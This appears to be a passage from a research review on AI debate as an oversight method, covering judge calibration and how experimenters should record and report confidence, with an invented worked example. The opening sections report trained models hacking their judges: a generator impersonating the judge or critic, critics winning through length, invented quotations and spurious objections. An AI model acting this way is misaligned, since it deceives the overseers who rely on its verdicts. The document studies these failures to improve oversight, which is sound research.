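Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer checker. The difference between debate and the baseline after accuracy peaked matters more. Debate kept accuracy near its peak, but under the baseline accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, so a developer without an answer key would not have known when to stop training. By 30% of the way through training, the generator was impersonating the judge or the critic in about 90% of its solutions.

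The researchers followed the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how well yes-or-no verdicts agree with the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how well a judge's verdicts match the correct ones, using the numbers of right and wrong solutions that the judge accepts and rejects. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are right. A judge who accepts 70 of the right ones and 5 of the wrong ones has an MCC of 0.73. If the generator learns to persuade the judge to accept 74 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones, the MCC falls to 0.34. The MCC fell steadily in the baseline and stayed stable for much longer under debate. It doesn't use the judge's confidence, so a verdict that the judge would repeat every time counts the same as one that wins five votes out of eight.

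The share of the judge's eight votes that go to a solution could be treated as the judge's confidence that the solution is right. The judge's overconfidence would then be the average reward minus the generator's accuracy, apart from penalties for bad formatting. On that reading, the baseline curves show the judge growing more overconfident during training, and debate slowed this growth. This is the closest the 2026 training studies come to evidence on calibration, though the researchers did not present it as such.

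Kenton and colleagues also found that in early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer replies and won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. They think debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge unless the designers restrict them. The researchers capped critiques at 50 to 150 words, which kept the game balanced but left critics less room to explain subtle errors. When they weakened the judge by removing its reasoning, the critic routinely invented quotations and swayed it easily. A rebuttal from the generator recovered part of the loss.

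In another early result, debates that allowed draws, so that the judge could decline to rule, did no better than the baseline and sometimes did worse. The researchers give no details, so the particular design could be the cause, but abstaining has not yet been shown to help in training.

Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent experiment in which Wells and colleagues trained debaters on easier mathematics problems. Wells and colleagues found that the generator's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. They tracked the generator's accuracy and the judge's verdicts but, again, not the judge's confidence. A developer who wants only good solutions may be able to tolerate a judge that rejects many of them, as long as better solutions still score higher, but an overseer who wants to rely on the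 verdicts could not.

The third recent contribution is a theoretical paper by Voudouris and colleagues. As Carro and colleagues summarise it, the paper shows that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and suggests that a diverse jury might reduce the danger. Carro and colleagues tested juries of model judges. In seven-judge panels drawn from different models, discussion after the debate raised accuracy from 58% to 64%, while in panels of copies of one model it went from 51% to 48%. In the panels of copies, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, even though those with right answers had started out more confident.

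### Averages and guarantees

A developer who wants to argue that a powerful system can't convince its overseer of a falsehood needs a limit on how often the judge errs that holds whatever the system does. Average accuracy and calibration don't provide one. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out what such a limit would require when one person reviews one model's claim, in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*.

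In their protocol, the reviewer asks for details and checks them, rejecting the claim at the first failed check and accepting it once enough checks have passed. For each check, someone must supply an upper bound on how often a false claim would pass, whatever the model answers, and a bound on how often the reviewer makes a mistake. If a false claim passes each check at most half the time, even allowing for reviewer mistakes, it will pass all five checks in at most 1 in 32 reviews. If the claim is true, and each round has a 98% chance that the model answers adequately and the reviewer checks correctly, it will pass all five about 90% of the time. More checks would catch more false claims but reject more true ones.

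These bounds come from the structure of the task. An organiser who checks a randomly chosen entry in a conference schedule has a known chance of finding a conflict, and the model can't argue the conflict away. Nobody has a comparable bound for a person reading a persuasive speech. If judges were right in 94% of their confident verdicts, we can predict how they will do on similar questions with similar debaters, but a system that chooses when to mislead them could do so on different questions or with different arguments. Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which a second language model did the checking. The answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

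*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that a protocol can produce a correct verdict from accurate statements without controlling what else the transcript conveys, because the framing of true evidence affects how people interpret it and what they decide next. Carro and colleagues' experiment suggests how this might happen. After a debate on one question, people did somewhat better on a different question about the same topic, though the change could be due to chance. If the effect is real, it helped in this case because the debate favoured the truth. A skilled debater might plant a false belief in the same way, and calibration on the debated question would not reveal it.

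### Results that would count as progress

Better calibration at equal accuracy would be the clearest sign that debate teaches judges when to doubt themselves. To test for it, experimenters could lengthen consultancies, or give their judges more quotations, until accuracy matched that of debate, and then compare the judges' confidence. The closest match so far with human judges is unfavourable to debate. People in New York who judged GPT-4's arguments were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies, and their log scores showed no gain from debate beyond any difference in accuracy. Arnesen and colleagues also found similar accuracy for debate and double consultancy on their easier questions, but they did not report the judge's calibration on them.

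Fewer confident errors would matter more than a lower average error. An experimenter needs about 300 verdicts given at 99%, all correct, to show with 95% confidence that such verdicts are wrong at most once in a hundred. In the New York experiment, human judges gave fewer than 154 verdicts at 99% after debates with human advocates, and about one in eight of their verdicts above 95% was wrong. A harder test would let the dishonest debater see many questions and choose which to lie about.

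The gain in calibration would also have to last through training and a change in how often the advocate is right, which happen together when a generator improves. The generator that Kenton and colleagues trained began slightly below its judge's own score of about 66% and reached 75%. A judge that was calibrated at the start and kept responding to solutions in the same way would therefore have been underconfident by the end. Elasky and colleagues propose checking before deployment whether the critic classifies solutions better than the judge and whether the judge verifies what the critic writes. Repeating that check at several points during training, and comparing the judge's confidence with its accuracy each time, would show whether debate keeps the judge calibrated while the debaters learn to persuade it.

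## How to report confidence and accuracy in these experiments

Several open questions about calibration under debate would be easier to answer if experimenters had recorded confidence differently or published a few more numbers. Experimenters have to make some of these choices before the first session, because later analysis cannot recover a probability that the scale did not let judges report, or compare debate with consultancy on questions that were used in only one of them.

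### Choices to make before collecting data

Experimenters should ask judges explicitly for a probability, with a question such as "What is the chance, from 50% to 100%, that your answer is right?" A request for "confidence from 0 to 100" doesn't make clear that the number is a probability. The scale should include 50%, so that a judge who has learned nothing can say so. It should also extend to 100%, because the judgments near 100% matter most to an overseer and a lower cap would merge them with less certain ones. A wrong answer at 100% makes the log score infinite, but experimenters can handle this in the analysis by using the Brier score as the main measure or by announcing in advance that they will count 100% as 99.5%.

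Judges should give an answer and a probability before they hear any argument and again at the end. A control group should answer twice with no arguments in between.

Experimenters should tell judges how often the advocate is right, for example by explaining that a coin toss decided which answer the consultant defends. A judge who doesn't know this has to guess how far to trust the consultant, and a bad guess will look like poor calibration. In the prompt for their model judges without personas, Rahman and colleagues described a consultant who argues that a claim is true or false, but did not state how often the consultant is right.

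A fresh coin toss should decide whether the consultant is honest in each session. Khan and colleagues point out that if every judge got exactly half honest consultants, a judge who had agreed with the first several would have reason to distrust the rest. Fresh tosses leave some judges with more honest consultants than others, so Khan and colleagues calculated each judge's accuracy separately for honest and dishonest consultants, then averaged the two.

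The answers also have a base rate. Rahman and colleagues gave model judges 146 true climate claims and 37 false ones, so a judge who called every claim true would have been right 80% of the time without reading an argument.

A bonus based on a proper score gives judges a reason to be honest only if they understand it, and many of Khan and colleagues' judges did not. A short quiz could catch misunderstandings beforehand. For example, if the bonus is one dollar minus the squared error, the quiz could ask what a judge who is 70% sure should report. That judge can expect 79 cents for saying 70%, 75 cents for saying 50% and 70 cents for saying 100%. Anyone who picks 100% needs another explanation. Experimenters should also keep feedback and the rule for ending a session the same in every condition.

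Each question should appear in every condition. Khan and colleagues did this with a Latin square, which rotates the conditions across judges. With four conditions, the first judge might see question 1 as a static debate, question 2 as a static consultancy, question 3 as an interactive debate and question 4 as an interactive consultancy. Each later judge sees the same questions with the conditions shifted by one more place. After four judges, every question has appeared once in each condition, and no judge has seen a question twice. They also randomised the order of the questions, which spreads the effects of practice across conditions.

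The experiment must also be large enough to measure calibration. Carro and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 200 participants, 20 for each combination of protocol and prior belief, to detect a medium-sized effect. A difference in overconfidence requires far more. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ between two conditions, each condition needs about this many independent judgments:

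n = 2 × 2.8² × v / δ²

Here v is the variance of confidence minus outcome, which is about 0.2 for judges like those in the published experiments. Detecting a difference of ten percentage points requires about 310 judgments per condition, and detecting a difference of five points requires about 1,250. None of the experiments with human judges came near 1,250 debates in its main test.

Experimenters should decide the exclusion rules in advance and publish the number of people excluded from each condition. Carro and colleagues screened out careless participants and also deleted some responses at random where one belief group was too large. People who rush may be unusually confident, so excluding more people from one condition than another could change the calibration results even if the protocols had the same effect.

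### A worked example with two conditions

Suppose an experimenter collects 200 consultancy judgments and 200 debate judgments, and in each condition judges give 40 answers at each of five confidence levels. The numbers are invented.

| Stated confidence | Judgments per condition | Right after consultancy | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 40 | 20 (50%) | 24 (60%) |
| 65% | 40 | 24 (60%) | 28 (70%) |
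| 75% | 40 | 28 (70%) | 32 (80%) |
| 85% | 40 | 30 (75%) | 34 (85%) |
| 95% | 40 | 34 (85%) | 38 (95%) |
| All | 200 | 136 (68%) | 156 (78%) |

The usual measures all favour debate:

| Measure | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Brier score | 0.2085 | 0.1585 |
| Calibration term | 0.0055 | 0.0015 |
| Resolution term | 0.0146 | 0.0146 |
| Accuracy term, a(1 − a) | 0.2176 | 0.1716 |
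| Type-2 AUROC | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy of the most confident 40% | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong answers at 95% confidence | 6 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

Judges in this table stated exactly the same confidences in both conditions, averaging 75%, but they were ten points more accurate at every confidence level after debates. This turned overconfidence of seven points into underconfidence of three. Reporting that debate more than halved calibration error and cut the Brier score by nearly a quarter would be arithmetically correct, but it would wrongly suggest that debate changed the judges' confidence. Reporting that debate made judges better at knowing when they were right would be incorrect.

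The Brier score improved by 0.050, of which 0.046 came from its accuracy term and 0.004 from its calibration term. Its resolution term did not change, so accuracy varied as much between confidence levels after consultancies as after debates.

The fall in ECE from consultancy to debate could be due to chance. With 40 judgments at each level, a perfectly calibrated judge would have an average ECE of about 0.05, which is a little below the consultancy figure and a little above the debate figure.

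An accurate summary would report that judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 68% after consultancies, with the same confidence in both. Judges were somewhat overconfident after consultancies and showed no clear miscalibration after debates. The summary would attribute this difference in calibration to higher accuracy after debates, without claiming that debate taught judges when to doubt themselves.

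### Curves, scores and coverage

A reliability curve should show how many judgments each point represents and how uncertain the point is. In the example, the debate judges were right on 95% of their 40 most confident answers, but the 95% interval for that share runs from about 83% to 99%. Without the interval, the point appears to lie exactly on the diagonal. The curve should also use only final verdicts, or show them separately from earlier ones.

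The choice of bins can change the shape of a calibration curve. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) presents CORP, a method that sets the bins from the data. The analyst starts with the share of correct answers at each stated confidence, from lowest to highest. Wherever the share falls from one confidence level to the next, the analyst pools the two and uses their combined share, repeating this until the shares never fall. The resulting curve converges on the true one as the sample grows. For the judge of ten questions in the first section, the curve would be flat between 70% and 90%, because the judge was right 75% of the time at both levels.

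A later paper with the same main title, *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), adds consistency bands to these curves. A consistency band shows where a perfectly calibrated judge's curve would probably fall in a sample of that size. If the whole curve lies inside the band, there is little evidence that the judge is miscalibrated.

CORP assumes that accuracy never falls as confidence rises, but it did for some model judges that Carro and colleagues gave false beliefs. If a judge's accuracy fell steadily as its confidence rose, CORP would pool all its answers into one flat line and hide the decline. Papers should therefore also publish the number of right and wrong answers at each confidence level before pooling.

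Papers that report an ECE should describe its bins. Roelofs and colleagues call the number of bins "absolutely critical" and warn that a biased estimate can lead developers to choose the wrong method for correcting a model's confidence. They propose a version that uses as many bins as possible while accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. Papers should also report the signed gap between average confidence and accuracy, which requires no bins and shows whether judges were overconfident or underconfident on average.

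A proper score should come with its formula and its parts, which readers can't separate without the individual judgments.

Analysts should compare the protocols' selective accuracy at equal coverage, not at the same confidence threshold. If consultancy made judges more confident, a threshold of 75% might keep half of the consultancy verdicts but only a third of the debate verdicts. In the example, the most confident 40% of answers were right 80% of the time after consultancies and 90% after debates. The gap over all answers is also ten points, so filtering by confidence does not increase debate's advantage. If the coverage cutoff falls within a confidence level, the analyst can count a proportional share of that level's right and wrong answers.

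Results should also include a separate error rate for verdicts given with more than 90% confidence. In the example, this rate is 15% after consultancies (95% interval about 7% to 29%) and 5% after debates (about 1% to 17%), so the intervals overlap widely. An overseer who planned to accept the debate verdicts unchecked would care more about the 17% upper bound than the 5% estimate.

### Discrimination when accuracy differs

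Type-2 AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.70 in the example although the resolution term stayed the same. The AUROC compares judges' confidence in right answers with their confidence in wrong ones, and debate changed how the wrong answers were spread across confidence levels. Judges gave 64 wrong answers after consultancies, 31% of them at the lowest confidence level and 9% at the highest. After debates they gave 44, with 36% at the lowest level and 5% at the highest. A rise in accuracy can therefore raise the AUROC even if judges use the confidence scale as before.

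Psychologists designed meta-d′ to allow for this. It builds on d′, which measures in standard deviations how far apart the evidence for two answers is. Meta-d′ is the d′ that would produce the observed confidence ratings in an ideal judge, whose confidence uses all the evidence behind the answer. The ratio meta-d′/d′ is 1 if a judge's confidence is as informative as their accuracy implies, and lower if it is less informative.

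For a judge with no preference for either answer, d′ is about 0.94 at 68% accuracy, the invented judges' accuracy after consultancies, and 1.54 at 78%, their accuracy after debates. An ideal judge who used five confidence levels equally often would have a type-2 AUROC of about 0.65 at 68% accuracy and 0.73 at 78%. The invented judges scored 0.66 and 0.70, so their meta-d′ is about 1.0 after consultancies and 1.3 after debates. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ therefore falls from about 1.1 to 0.85. By this measure, the judges' confidence was less informative relative to their accuracy after debates, although their AUROC was higher.

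The ratio assumes that evidence for each answer follows a bell curve with the same spread, which may not be true of arguments about a story. It is also unstable when a condition has few wrong answers. Papers should report the AUROC, the ratio and the accuracy together, because the ratio can mislead on its own and the AUROC can't be compared between conditions of unequal accuracy.

### Honest consultants, dishonest consultants and resampling

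Papers should report judges' accuracy and confidence separately for honest and dishonest consultants. Suppose that half of the 200 invented consultancies had honest consultants, and that judges were right in 88 of those 100 sessions and 48 of the other 100. If average confidence was 75% in both groups, judges were 13 points underconfident with honest consultants and 27 points overconfident with dishonest ones. Pooling the groups would show only seven points of overconfidence. Separate results also let readers estimate how judges would do with an adviser who is usually right.

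Confidence intervals should account for repeated judges and questions. If all the judgments in the example were independent, the ten-point gain in accuracy would have a 95% interval from about 1 to 19 points. If instead each condition had 20 different judges who gave ten judgments each, and answers by the same judge had a correlation of 0.1, the interval would widen to about −2 to 22 points. The gain would then no longer be statistically significant.

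The analyst can produce such an interval by resampling. They draw judges at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, then draw questions in the same way. They keep the judgments that the drawn judges made on the drawn questions, recalculate every measure for both conditions, and record the differences. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences is the interval. If the same judges took part in both conditions, each judge drawn must be included in both, so that differences between judges cancel out.

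Resampling works poorly with few units. Carro and colleagues resampled their ten topics to get an interval of 49% to 67% for the accuracy of people who read a debate and then answered a related question. Treating the 89 participants as independent gives a slightly wider interval, about 48% to 69%. Resampling by topic should normally widen the interval, so ten topics were probably too few to show how much topics vary. It is better to spread judgments over many questions than to collect many on a few.

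### What the published experiments reported

The table covers the main experiments that compared debate with consultancy.

| Experiment | Confidence recorded | Published | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Probability before the session and at every turn | Reliability curves from all turns, ECE of final verdicts, average log score, accuracy at 95% confidence or more | Interval for the ECE, parts of the log score, type-2 AUROC, accuracy by coverage |
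| Khan and colleagues | Final probability, from 55% to 95% | Reliability curves with intervals, Brier scores, accuracy by coverage, variation between judges and questions | First answers, parts of the Brier score, type-2 AUROC |
| Rahman and colleagues | Rating from 0 to 100, before and after | Reliability curves and Brier scores before and after, accuracy by first rating and by the consultant's side | Meaning of the rating as a probability, parts of the Brier score, accuracy by coverage |
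| Carro and colleagues, human judges | Rating from 0 to 100, before and after | Average confidence beside accuracy, accuracy after debate above two thresholds | Reliability curve, proper score, accuracy by coverage after consultancy |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Probability from a fine-tuned model judge | Accuracy under each protocol, a calibration check when they built the judge | Calibration under each protocol |
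| Kenton and colleagues (2024) | None in the main comparison | Accuracy on nine tasks | Confidence |
| Elasky and colleagues | None | Macro-F1, with plain accuracy in the update | Confidence |

Two of the four experiments with human judges published all or part of their accuracy by coverage, and none split a proper score into its components. These gaps matter most when comparing papers. Only Michael and colleagues reported ECE, and Carro and colleagues' average ratings can't replace the Brier scores that Khan and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues reported.

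If papers released their raw judgments, readers could fill most of these gaps. Michael and colleagues released a dataset of their sessions, and Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues put their code and data online. A useful file has one row per judgment, with codes for the judge, the question and the transcript. Each row also needs the condition, the side the consultant defended, the correct answer, every answer and probability the judge gave, in order, and the time taken. Excluded judgments should stay in the file, with the reason for exclusion, so that readers can test whether the results depend on leaving them out.

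For language models, the file should include the exact model version, the prompt, the order of the answers, and both the written confidence and the token probabilities if the experimenters collected them. The confidence should come from the same run as the verdict. Khan and colleagues took GPT-4-Turbo's confidence from a prompt for choosing persuasive drafts, which asked only for A or B, and used separate prompts for judging. A model's accuracy can change when it reasons before answering, so a reliability curve should use the accuracy of the verdicts that the confidence refers to.
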